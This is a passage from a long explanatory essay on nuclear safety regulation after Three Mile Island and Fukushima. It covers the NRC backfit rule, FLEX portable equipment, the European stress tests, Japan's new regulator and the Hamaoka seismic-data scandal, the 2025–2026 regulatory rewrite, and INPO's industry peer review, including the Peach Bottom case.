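Suppose that a flood wall would lower the yearly chance of an accident that costs 190 billion dollars, as Fukushima did, by 1 in 100,000. The expected saving is 1.9 million dollars a year, or 57 million over thirty years. Discounting future savings at 7 per cent a year, one of the rates that American agencies use, reduces the total to about 24 million. If the wall costs 20 million dollars, the benefit is slightly more than the cost. But if the true reduction is 1 in a million, the benefit is only about 2.4 million, far less than the cost.

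Ordinary operation is unlikely to settle which figure is right, because a hundred reactors, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, would have one such accident in a thousand years on average. The test therefore compares the cost of the wall, which a contractor can quote to within a few per cent, with an estimate of its benefit that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. The utility that would have to pay for the wall usually knows the plant best and has the most reason to argue that the benefit is small.

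Some rules do pass the test. In 1988 the NRC used it to justify a rule on station blackout, which required each plant to show that it could keep its core cool for a set time, usually four or eight hours, without any alternating-current power. The agency estimated that the rule would cost the industry about 60 million dollars, a modest sum for the risk it removed. But the NRC assumed that someone would restore grid power or start a diesel generator within hours, and at Fukushima restoring grid power took more than a week.

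### Portable pumps and old flood levels

In July 2011, four months after the Fukushima accident, an NRC task force of six senior staff published twelve recommendations. The first and most ambitious was to create one consistent framework for accidents beyond the design basis, because the task force thought the NRC's requirements for them had developed piecemeal, with some binding and others voluntary. The other recommendations were more concrete, such as having plants recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards, prepare for a much longer station blackout, install containment vents that would work without power, and plan for accidents at several reactors at once. The commissioners never adopted the framework, but they acted on most of the other recommendations in some form.

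On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders. The first required every plant to be able to keep its cores, containments and spent fuel pools cool indefinitely after losing all power from the grid and its own generators. The second required reliable vents at boiling water reactors with small containments like those at Fukushima. The third required better gauges for the water level in spent fuel pools, because for days nobody at Fukushima knew whether the fuel in the pools was still covered. The commissioners treated the first two orders as necessary for adequate protection, which spared them the backfit rule's cost test, and exempted the third from the rule.

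The industry met the first order with a programme called FLEX. A plant first relies on its batteries and on pumps driven by steam from the reactor. Staff then bring portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables from protected buildings at the plant and attach them to connections installed in advance. If the emergency continues, trucks or aircraft bring larger equipment within about a day from one of two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix. Every plant keeps at least one more set of the main equipment than it has reactors. The industry's trade association later put total spending on the industry's response to Fukushima at more than 4 billion dollars.

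FLEX works on the same principle as the symptom-based procedures of 1980, because it does not depend on predicting what will cause the loss of power. It is also much cheaper than rebuilding a plant to withstand a larger flood. Its weakness is that tired people have to drag heavy equipment into place and connect it, perhaps in the dark after an earthquake. The equipment also has to survive whatever disabled the plant, and that led to a long dispute.

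On the day of the orders, the NRC had also told every operator to recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods. Many plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers knew less about faults and extreme rain. At most plants, operators reported that at least one kind of flood could be worse than the designers had assumed. At many plants in the central and eastern United States, they found a larger earthquake hazard.

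In 2016 the NRC's staff sent the commissioners a rule that would make the 2012 orders permanent and require the emergency equipment to work under the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two, but the majority removed that requirement. Under the final rule, operators must protect the equipment only against the hazards in the plant's original design basis.

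The majority argued that the NRC had not shown that all plants needed more than this for adequate protection. The agency was already reviewing the new hazard figures plant by plant and could order changes wherever it found a real problem. The two dissenting commissioners, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, replied that the main lesson of Fukushima had been to prepare for the hazard a site actually faces, and that the majority had settled for calculations several decades old. Both sides accepted that many operators had already taken the new figures into account, but they disagreed about whether an operator should be free to stop doing so. An owner may drop a voluntary measure if its budget shrinks, which can happen when electricity prices fall.

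The backfit test had a clearer effect on the decision about vent filters. When pressure threatens to burst a containment, operators may have to release steam through a vent, and after core damage this steam carries radioactive material. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended adding filters to the vents, at about 15 million dollars per reactor. The staff calculated that the measurable benefits did not cover the cost, because the filters were so unlikely to be needed, so they justified them as an additional layer of defence in depth. The commissioners declined to order filters in 2013 and stopped considering them two years later. Several European countries had already installed such filters after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

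### Stress tests in Europe

The European Union began its review of nuclear plants, which became known as the stress tests, within weeks of Fukushima. Operators had to calculate how far beyond the design basis an earthquake or flood could go before a plant lost its ability to cool the fuel, and how long the plant could cope without power or a heat sink. National regulators checked the results, and teams of experts from other countries then reviewed the regulators' work. Seventeen countries took part, including Switzerland and Ukraine.

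Checking that a plant meets its design basis does not show how much margin it has beyond that. Blandford and May describe flooding as prone to a "cliff edge" effect, in which slightly higher water can make the consequences far worse, as when it first reaches a room full of switchgear. A plant can comply with every rule and still be within a few centimetres of the water level at which this happens.

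The European Commission published the results in October 2012. Of the 145 reactors the reviewers checked, 54 did not meet current standards for calculating earthquake risk and 62 did not meet those for floods. In 81 cases, the plant did not store its severe-accident equipment where it would survive a general disaster. The Commission estimated that improvements across the EU would cost 10 to 25 billion euros.

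But it had no power to close a plant or require a repair, so each country decided what to do next. France went furthest, with its regulator requiring a "hardened core" of equipment at every plant that would survive events well beyond the design basis, including an additional diesel generator for each reactor in its own strong building. The state-controlled utility, EDF, also set up a national team that can bring pumps and power to any site within a day. Most European countries already reviewed each plant every ten years against modern standards, which made upgrades easier to demand there than in the United States, where the regulator has to justify each one separately.

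### Japan's new regulator and the Hamaoka data

In September 2012, Japan replaced its regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission attached to the environment ministry rather than the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The NRA's new standards took effect in July 2013, and a change in the law required existing plants to meet them regardless of cost. The owner of a shut-down reactor had to pass a new review before restarting it.

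The standards addressed what had failed at Fukushima. Operators had to calculate the largest tsunami that could plausibly reach their site and keep it away from essential equipment. They had to provide more sources of power, and ways to cool the fuel if all the permanently installed equipment failed. They could not place important buildings over an active fault, which the NRA defined as one that could have moved in the past 120,000 years or so.

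The NRA has enforced these standards even when this was expensive. It made Kyushu Electric shut down a reactor at Sendai in 2020 because the company had missed a deadline for building an emergency control centre to withstand terrorist attacks. In 2024 it rejected an application for the first time, because the owner of the Tsuruga 2 reactor could not rule out an active fault under the building.

Before the accident Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied about 30 per cent of its electricity. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that 15 have restarted since then. One of them is Unit 6 of the huge Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, restarted earlier in 2026 (Yamaguchi, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, 2026). In September, 11 of the 54 reactors were operating, 20 were offline,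 and owners were dismantling most of the rest, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

The executives in that headline ran Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility. Its only nuclear plant, Hamaoka, stands on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in the zone where seismologists expect a great earthquake along the Nankai Trough. After the Fukushima accident, the government asked the company to shut the plant down. Chubu built a sea wall 22 metres high and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors.

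For the review, Chubu had to calculate the strongest ground motion the plant might experience, which determines how strong its buildings and pipes must be. Simulations of the same earthquake give different results depending on the assumptions. Chubu told the NRA that it had accounted for this by generating 20 sets of seismic waves and selecting the one closest to the average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), a committee of outside lawyers found that employees had first picked the set they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look like the average. The committee found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments it had doubts about. The other 17 had too little documentation to judge.

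The trick is hard for a reviewer to detect. The average of 20 simulations is informative only if nobody has hand-picked them, and the NRA did not see the discarded results. Its reviewers examined Chubu's applications for about a decade before suspending the review in December 2025, after an investigation that began with a whistleblower's tip. Other employees had raised concerns inside the company in 2019 and 2021, but World Nuclear News reports that senior management dismissed them.

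The falsification had begun by about 2012 and continued for nearly as long as the new regulator had existed. The committee did not link the president or chairman directly to it. But management had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the responsible team over the review's slow progress, which may have pushed staff into wrongdoing. The stricter regulator had also made falsification more tempting by making approval harder to obtain.

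Chubu's president and chairman resigned in September 2026, and the company withdrew its applications but intends to reapply after reforming itself. It expects a special loss of 380 billion yen, according to the headline of *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026). On 26 November it gave the government an improvement plan and announced action against seven former executives, including asking one former president to return half of six months' pay (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026).

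The official penalty was still pending at the start of December. Zhang's Xinhua dispatch *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026) cited Japanese reports that NRA staff had placed the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty would probably follow by the end of the year.

The NRA stopped the review before either reactor had restarted, so the scandal does not show that Japan's reform failed. But the 2012 parliamentary inquiry had blamed regulators for deferring to utilities that knew more than they did. Making the regulator independent removed much of the reason for that deference, but the utilities still know more, and they do most of the calculations on which a licence depends. A regulator that cannot repeat those calculations has to trust the utility or wait for someone inside it to speak up.

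### Which lessons operators adopted

Blandford and May found that operators adopted improvements to day-to-day operations more readily than costly defences against an uncertain disaster, and the American experience after 1979 fits this pattern. A well-trained crew with clear procedures makes fewer mistakes, so the plant shuts down less often and sells more electricity, and the owner sees the benefit within a year or two. A higher flood wall will probably earn nothing during the career of the manager who pays for it.

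Fort Calhoun, a plant on the Missouri River in Nebraska, is one example. The NRC had told the plant's owner to protect it against water up to 1,014 feet above sea level, and the owner contested this for a time. In June 2011 the river rose to nearly 1,007 feet and surrounded the plant, whose barriers reached 1,009 feet. The river had reached a similar level in 1952.

Blandford and May based their finding on a brief survey of a few accidents and incidents and did not count recommendations systematically. They wrote in early 2012, before FLEX, the European upgrades and Japan's sea walls, all of which cost a great deal and produced no extra electricity. These are exceptions, but each came after a disaster had made the danger vivid and depended on a regulator or government willing to set aside the usual weighing of costs. The US industry also chose the cheaper kind of protection. It bought portable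 pumps, which suit many emergencies, and the NRC did not require it to protect them against the larger floods in its own calculations.

### The rewrite under Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance and to license new reactors much faster. The order called for final rules within 18 months, by late November 2026. Most of the proposals appeared in the summer of 2026. The largest, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, came out in July and is more than 550 pages long.

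The case for revision is serious. Many of the rules assume a large water-cooled reactor, so a company with a small reactor of another type has to request exemptions from requirements that make no sense for it. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the July proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC itself later decided that some of the rules that followed Three Mile Island were useless. The inquiries of 1979 also offer some support. According to Blandford and May, one of the inquiries' main lessons was that a mass of detailed rules had led operators to believe, sometimes wrongly, that a plant that met them all must be safe.

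The NRC estimates that the July proposal would save the agency and the industry 1.86 billion dollars in total, or 802 million when it discounts future savings at 7 per cent a year. The savings from removing a requirement are fairly certain and start soon, while the added risk, if there is any, is a small change in a small probability. Uncertainty about the safety benefit therefore makes an old rule hard to defend, just as it made a new flood wall hard to justify under the backfit test.

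The NRC also says it considered how more nuclear power would benefit the economy and national security, as both the order and a 2024 law direct. This gives the commissioners a reason to approve reactors that is unrelated to safety, though it does not make the NRC a promoter of the industry like its predecessor.

Several of the changes affect rules that the accidents prompted or that govern how plants respond to an accident. The table lists the main changes and their status at the start of December 2026.

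| Subject | Connection with the accidents | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | The NRC rewrote these rules in 1980 after Three Mile Island. | More flexible routes to approval and less prescriptive detail | Proposed, July 2026 |
| Design basis | At Fukushima the tsunami exceeded it. | New definitions, with draft guidance that sets thresholds for sorting events into those within and beyond the design basis | Proposed, July 2026 |
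| Earthquake design | Plants recalculated their hazards after Fukushima. | Requirements graded by risk | Proposed, September 2026 |
| New requirements for existing plants | The NRC tightened the backfit rule after the wave of demands that followed Three Mile Island. | Revised procedure | Proposed, September 2026 |
| Independent safety committee | The Kemeny Commission wanted to strengthen it. | Reviews limited to novel or safety-significant matters | Direct final rule, announced November 2026 |

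The September proposals come from a second broad package, which *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) summarises. The package would also change what plants must report about events short of an emergency, and near-miss studies rely on those reports. The 2019 rule on portable equipment is not among the 17 provisions of the July proposal that Nuclear News describes.

The new treatment of the design basis may matter most in the long run. The executive order calls for thresholds that keep safety assessments focused on "credible, realistic risks". A published threshold could improve on the unspoken judgements of the past because outsiders can challenge it. But before 2011, TEPCO and its regulator had not treated a tsunami as large as the one that struck Fukushima as a credible risk that called for action. There are rarely enough records to say with confidence whether a flood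 that comes once in several thousand years falls above or below a threshold.

Few of these changes were final by early December, and the big packages of July and September appear still to be proposals. The NRC announced the first major change to reactor rules completed under the order on 22 October, according to the agency announcement reproduced in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule lets companies support a licence application with test results from demonstration reactors run for the Energy Department or the Department of War, but they must still identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. In November the agency announced the rule on its independent safety committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee's chairman welcomed the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee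 Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), and the committee will still review first-of-a-kind designs.

Another proposal has drawn more public attention, though it did not come from any of the accidents. For about fifty years the NRC has required plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when those doses are already below the legal limits. Associated Press' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) calls this principle foundational. The NRC now wants to replace it with fixed thresholds and, in some circumstances, allow higher doses to the public.

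Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the two congressional subcommittees that fund the NRC, objected to this proposal in a letter of 18 September 2026, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published. They supported efficient regulation in principle but doubted that the agency had examined the combined effect of so many changes. They counted 27 rulemakings covering 47 regulations, along with 71 guidance documents. They gave the NRC 15 days to explain the basis for each change, hand over any formal staff dissents, and name the results that would lead it to restore a requirement it had removed.

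In the letter, Kaptur and Murray also asked which inspections and reviews the NRC had postponed or narrowed to free staff for the rewrite. The NRC has "rebaselined" its Reactor Oversight Process, the programme under which its inspectors check operating plants, meaning that it has reset the amount and kind of inspection it regards as normal. Kaptur and Murray treated the extent of any cuts as an open question. It bears on all the other changes, because if the NRC relaxes a rule that turns out to have mattered, its inspectors are among the people most likely to notice before an accident.

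## How American operators came to inspect one another

Both the NRC and INPO, the industry's own inspection body, inspect American nuclear plants. Every US utility that runs a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, which sends teams to watch the operators at work, review the plant's records and grade the result. Some members of each team come from other utilities. INPO has no legal power over its members, which fund it and fill its board with their own executives. Yet *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

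### One accident could close every plant

William Lee of Duke Power, the first chairman of INPO's board, explained the motive to the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in March 1980. He said that the industry had been wrong to equate safety with compliance, and that Three Mile Island had also taught the utilities "our interdependence one with the other" (NRC transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980).

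A utility could run its plant well and still lose the use of it because of someone else's mistake. In the spring of 1979 the NRC had several utilities shut down reactors made by the company that had supplied Three Mile Island, until they had made changes. Lee's own company, Duke, owned three of those reactors. Even a distant accident could have this effect. After the accident at Fukushima, the German government decided to close every reactor in the country.

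The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on compensation for nuclear accidents, also ties the owners together financially. Each plant carries $500 million of ordinary liability insurance. If damage to the public exceeds that amount, the owners of all power reactors of 100 megawatts or more share the excess equally (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The current maximum is $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, of which an owner has to pay no more than $24.714 million in any one year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2023) set these figures and must adjust them for inflation at least every five years. A 5 per cent surcharge for administrative costs brings the total to about $165.9 million, according to Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023).

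With 95 reactors in the scheme, the shared layer comes to about 15 billion dollars before the surcharge. A company with ten reactors could owe almost 1.6 billion dollars, spread over seven years, for an accident at a plant it had no connection to. But when the utilities founded INPO in 1979, an owner could owe at most 5 million dollars per reactor. Shared liability can therefore hardly have been the main reason for creating INPO, although it is now a good reason to keep the organization.

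Joseph Rees, a political scientist, wrote the best-known account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities after Three Mile Island, when each depended on the conduct of all the others. Despite the shared danger, any one utility could economise on its own plant and rely on the rest to be careful. Rees argued that INPO overcame this problem by turning the utilities into a community with its own standards of conduct, in which a chief executive whose plant fell short lost standing among his peers. This arrangement, which he called communitarian regulation, had to displace an older attitude, common among executives who had made their careers in coal-fired plants, that a reactor was just another way to boil water.

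It helped that most utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their own area, so they lost no customers by telling each other how to run a plant. It also helped that there were few of them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. The commission thought that in oil, as in nuclear power, the reputation of the whole industry, and perhaps its survival, depended on its worst performers. But it said INPO would be hard to copy, partly because only 26 utilities owned all the American power reactors, at 66 sites.

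Much of what INPO asks for also saves money, because it keeps the plant running. Jeff Place, an INPO vice president, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

### When INPO began

Sources give different dates for INPO's founding, mostly because they refer to different steps. Four industry associations announced the plan on 28 June 1979, three months after the accident at Three Mile Island. In *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives*, NRC official Mattson (1979) reported that the organisers still had no site, director or board and had yet to convince about 250 chief executives. On 5 September, Loftness (1979) sent the NRC's chairman a paper on the subject that was still a draft. WANO's *Our history* and Public Utilities Fortnightly's *We Need an INPO for Wildfires* (2025) both date INPO's start to December 1979, which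 is the best date for the formal founding. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants* gives 1980, the year INPO began inspecting plants.

WANO also describes INPO as a response to the recommendations of the Kemeny Commission. The commission did recommend that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, but it reported in October, four months after the utilities had announced their plan, so they had not waited for the government to suggest it. The dates also fit a less flattering explanation in The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, that the industry became better organised to head off more onerous government action.

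### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

Lee and his colleagues considered 107 candidates for INPO's first president and chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine. Zack Pate, who later succeeded him, had also commanded nuclear submarines and, according to the Naval Submarine League, had been a special assistant to Admiral Hyman Rickover. Rickover created the navy's reactor programme and ran it for three decades. He insisted that officers understand their reactors in detail and take personal responsibility for them, and he sent examiners aboard to test the crews.

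Wilkinson brought the same outlook to INPO. He told the NRC's commissioners that managers should expect perfection, because although they would never get it, if they set their standard at 90 per cent they would not get that either. INPO therefore wrote what it called benchmarks of excellence, which go beyond the legal minimum. It tells a utility what result to achieve, such as supervisors who regularly watch and correct work, and lets it choose the method.

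By March 1980 INPO had a budget of 11 million dollars and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. Wilkinson wanted every inspection team always to include some borrowed staff, the "peers" in peer review. They knew how plants really ran, and they would return to their own plants having learned from the good and bad practices of many others.

GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports that INPO's teams were visiting each plant about every 17 months. The teams look at management, operations, maintenance, training, radiation protection and the physical condition of the equipment. For each objective, an evaluator notes what people at the plant do, compares it with the benchmark and writes a finding and a recommendation. The team then presents its results to the utility's chief executive in person. INPO also gives the plant an overall grade from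 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and sends a smaller team to check on progress at plants with poor grades.

A utility's report is confidential, but the other members learn its grade. According to Claims Journal, chief executives must attend a meeting where INPO discusses its evaluations of their plants, and those with poor results must tell the others how they are responding. Rees described INPO's president showing the executives everyone's grades by name. Michael Morris, the head of American Electric Power, told reporters in 2010, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." He said he always knew what was going on at his company's one nuclear station but knew less about its coal plants.

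A poor grade also costs money. INPO's founders intended from the beginning to make membership a condition of joining a new mutual insurance scheme. The utilities' own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers damage to a plant and the cost of replacement electricity while it is shut. NEIL receives INPO's reports, and Wallace, a former utility executive, says in a 2011 presentation, *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, that the grade affects both the premium and the coverage. GAO found that in 1991 the companies that insured plants against claims from the public did not receive the reports. The financial pressure therefore came mainly from the risk to the owner's property and income.

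INPO's other two main activities address weaknesses that the Kemeny Commission found. One is accrediting plants' training programmes against standards that INPO sets. The NRC relies on this accreditation instead of approving the courses itself. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority.

INPO also shares operating experience among its members. Its staff collect reports of equipment failures and mistakes from every plant, pick out those that could happen elsewhere and warn all members. In February 1990, for example, they warned that several plants had wrongly adjusted the same type of relief valve, which could then leak enough to disable a safety system. A utility can thus learn from far more reactor-years of operation than its own plants can supply. But a warning helps only if someone at the receiving plant reads it and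 changes what the operators do.

### Peach Bottom, 1984–1988

Peach Bottom stands on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania, downstream of Three Mile Island. Philadelphia Electric ran its two reactors and owned them jointly with other utilities. INPO's dealings with Philadelphia Electric are unusually well documented because Pate described them in a long letter to the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

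In December 1984 INPO's team found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining. Supervisors were unwilling to confront people about poor work, and plant managers believed that head office might overrule them if they tried. INPO came back early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. According to the *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO found 431 shortcomings in that evaluation, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. The company's managers were so defensive when they heard the results that Pate sent the chief executive, James Everett, a special letter.

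In April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to complain about a recent mistake with the control rods. Other plants had made similar mistakes, but Philadelphia Electric had not trained its operators on them. The NRC also proposed a $200,000 fine over the control rods, and its inspectors reported complacency and sloppy work. INPO's next team, in October 1986, saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

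Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO had criticised the supervision of the operators for years but had not discovered the sleeping. Six General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired in late 1986 to make the control room more professional, reported it to the company's managers without result and then went to the NRC. In 1985, according to Three Mile Island Alert, an NRC inspector had seen an operator dozing at the controls, but the agency charged no violation.

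The company was no more willing to listen after the shutdown. At Everett's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery. Both the panel and INPO concluded that the trouble began at head office. But the company blamed the plant and removed its manager, shift supervisors and operators from their jobs, while nobody at head office appeared to suffer any consequences. INPO inspected again in September 1987 and put Peach Bottom back in the lowest category. When INPO's staff presented more problems the following month, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

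In December INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation. The company refused until Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. INPO's reviewer found about seven inches of interview records and no written conclusions. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

Pate then bypassed Everett and wrote to the board on 11 January 1988. He called the staff's behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but held corporate management responsible, writing that a habit of playing down or ignoring problems had spread from the top of the company. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the leaders of the NRC, giving up much of the confidentiality INPO normally insists on.

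Austin told the NRC on 29 January that senior management accepted full responsibility but that Pate's letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later. Everett retired in April, and Three Mile Island Alert links both departures to Pate's criticism. The plant restarted in 1989 under new managers, some of them veterans of the nuclear navy.

INPO helped get an unwilling company to change, but it took more than three years. Inspections, low grades and private meetings had not been enough. By the time Pate wrote to the board, the NRC had closed the plant, and the company was paying an extra 5 million dollars a month for replacement electricity. Nobody can know whether the same letter would have led to the leadership's removal in early 1986, when INPO already had most of the evidence. The case showed that INPO was prepared to bypass a chief executive, and Wallace lists escalation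 to a company's board among its methods.

Pate's objection to adding more oversight is open to question. The company planned several new layers, including quality inspectors on every shift and outside experts to advise the board. Pate considered this excessive because it would weaken the managers directly in charge. His objection reflects the navy's view that the person in command answers for everything. He also suspected that the General Electric engineers had made the operators behave even worse, since the operators resented them. But at Peach Bottom the people in command had failed, and the NRC learned of it from engineers who worked outside the normal chain of command. At Hamaoka, too, the regulator's investigation began with a whistleblower.

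### What outsiders cannot check

The public does not normally see INPO's reports or grades. INPO told GAO that people at a plant would be less candid if their words might be published. It also argued that a utility facing public criticism would become defensive and do only what the rules required. Hatamura's committee questioned witnesses about Fukushima in private for similar reasons. The argument is plausible, but Philadelphia Electric's managers were defensive even though INPO's reports were confidential. Blandford and May think INPO balances openness and privacy well, because it keeps the grades private while information about operating procedures and their consequences is public.

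Secrecy also reduced what the NRC published. Over two years around 1990, the agency dropped about 12 public notices about safety problems because INPO had already warned the operators confidentially. It was still issuing about 90 notices a year, and utilities had to report the underlying events publicly. GAO nevertheless recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned operators about the same problem. The campaign group Public Citizen sued to obtain INPO's warnings from the NRC, but lost in 1990 and again on appeal in 1992.

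Public Citizen later obtained confidential INPO evaluations from 1992 and 1993 (56 of them, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*) and compared them with the NRC's public reports on the same plants. The NRC's reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings that INPO had found, and only 13 of 35 problems with training and qualification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. An NRC spokesman replied that INPO looks at more than safety, so its lists are bound to be longer. That is true, but it is a weak explanation for omitting training problems, because training determines how operators respond in an emergency. The count also gives equal weight to a rusty component and a badly trained crew, so it doesn't measure how much danger the NRC's reports left out.

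It is even harder to judge whether INPO's grades are reliable, because there is no public record that would let researchers check whether plants with poor grades later had more trouble. They have only a few cases like Peach Bottom, where the grade improved while discipline in the control room was collapsing.

The other worry is conflict of interest. Utilities fund INPO and lend it staff, and an evaluator who is hard on another company's plant knows that its employees may later inspect his own. INPO's defenders reply that its members have the strongest possible interest in catching a bad operator. They add that INPO has a permanent professional staff and that, although the industry helps write the standards, INPO makes the final decision.

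The reply is convincing for a plant that is clearly worse than the rest, because the other owners bear part of the risk and gain nothing from its low standards. It is less convincing for a weakness that all the plants share. Evaluators who compare a plant with the industry's best practice may not notice a fault that the best plants also have, and no member would welcome a finding that every plant needed an expensive change. INPO also concentrates on how people run plants. As Blandford and May point out, many lessons do not concern operations, such as how high a sea wall should be.

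### The regulator behind INPO

INPO can embarrass a chief executive, but only the NRC can order a reactor to shut down. Rees considered that power essential to INPO's success and called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that ignores INPO risks drawing the NRC's attention. Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the oil-spill commission, told reporters that any offshore-drilling version of INPO should supplement strong federal regulation.

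The regulator can be tempted to rely on INPO in turn. In 1981 NRC teams carried out ten special inspections of how plants were managed. The following year the agency cut these to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar and more comprehensive work. The NRC continued its thousands of routine inspections, and in 1991 GAO found no evidence that it was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own. But the special inspections had also been meant to judge INPO's effectiveness, so cutting them left the NRC less able to check the organization it was relying on.

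The NRC and INPO can both miss the same problem if each assumes that the other is watching. The Nation reports that the NRC's fines and citations fell sharply in the late 1990s, after Congress threatened its budget. In those years acid was eating through the steel lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and neither organisation noticed. Workers discovered the damage in 2002.

### Reactor start-ups outside the system

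INPO developed around large water-cooled reactors and the utilities that run them. Dozens of new companies now want to build other kinds, and many plan to run the plants themselves. Camacho reported in April 2026 that of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for new reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy did not commit to joining but did not rule it out, and the other four gave no answer.

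Aalo said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before it knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. This is reasonable, and Place accepts that INPO developed its methods for a different kind of plant. A company that has not built its reactor also has no operators to observe. But Scott Morris, the former NRC official, thought there was also a commercial reason. In his view, start-ups question any expense that does not directly help them make money, and they have not seen how INPO's advice can lead to fewer costly shutdowns.

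INPO has made some progress since then. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). But TerraPower was already in the supplier programme and is not one of the nine companies in the pilot. Meanwhile, new reactors of five designs achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction between June and early November, according to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

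The start-ups also have weaker ties to other reactor owners than the utilities do. Only reactors of at least 100 megawatts contribute to the shared layer of Price-Anderson insurance. Most of the pilot companies' designs are smaller, so their owners would pay nothing towards an accident at a large plant. An accident at a start-up's reactor would still hurt the utilities, because the public might turn against all reactors. Place called this a risk to the entire industry. Insurers may be more persuasive than INPO. They consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, much as its founders intended in 1979.

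Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to reduce inspections at power plants. Nuclear News reports that when President Trump nominated him to the NRC, he had been working at INPO since June 2024, on loan from the utility Southern Nuclear. He therefore knows first-hand how thorough INPO is, but critics can fairly object that he is relying on the merits of an organisation he recently worked for.

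His argument is strongest for the existing plants, whose owners all belong to INPO. Even there, it assumes that INPO would be as effective when backed by a less demanding regulator, and the Peach Bottom case gives reason to doubt that. The argument does not cover a start-up that stays out of INPO. The pilot's test reactors run under the Energy Department's authority, but a company that later sells electricity commercially will normally need an NRC licence. If it has not joined INPO by then, the NRC's inspectors may be the only outsiders who regularly watch its operators at work.

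## How peer review was extended to the rest of the world

INPO inspected only American plants, though an accident abroad could hurt its members as much as one at home. No comparable body existed elsewhere, and Soviet and Western operators had little contact. Peter Prozesky, who took over the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 2016, told Nuclear Engineering International that before Chernobyl the industry "was split along Cold War lines". Romanov, the deputy director of a Soviet institute for atomic information, later admitted in the IAEA's bulletin that neither Soviet experts nor the public had taken even Three Mile Island particularly seriously.

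Chernobyl gave the Soviet Union and the West a reason to talk. According to Monica Washington's *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, the Soviet government had been reluctant to cooperate with the IAEA, but it invited the agency's director general and its head of nuclear safety to assess the damage before any other foreign experts. The accident also hurt Western utilities, even though their own regulators would never have licensed that type of reactor. The Netherlands, for example, abruptly dropped its plans for two new reactors.

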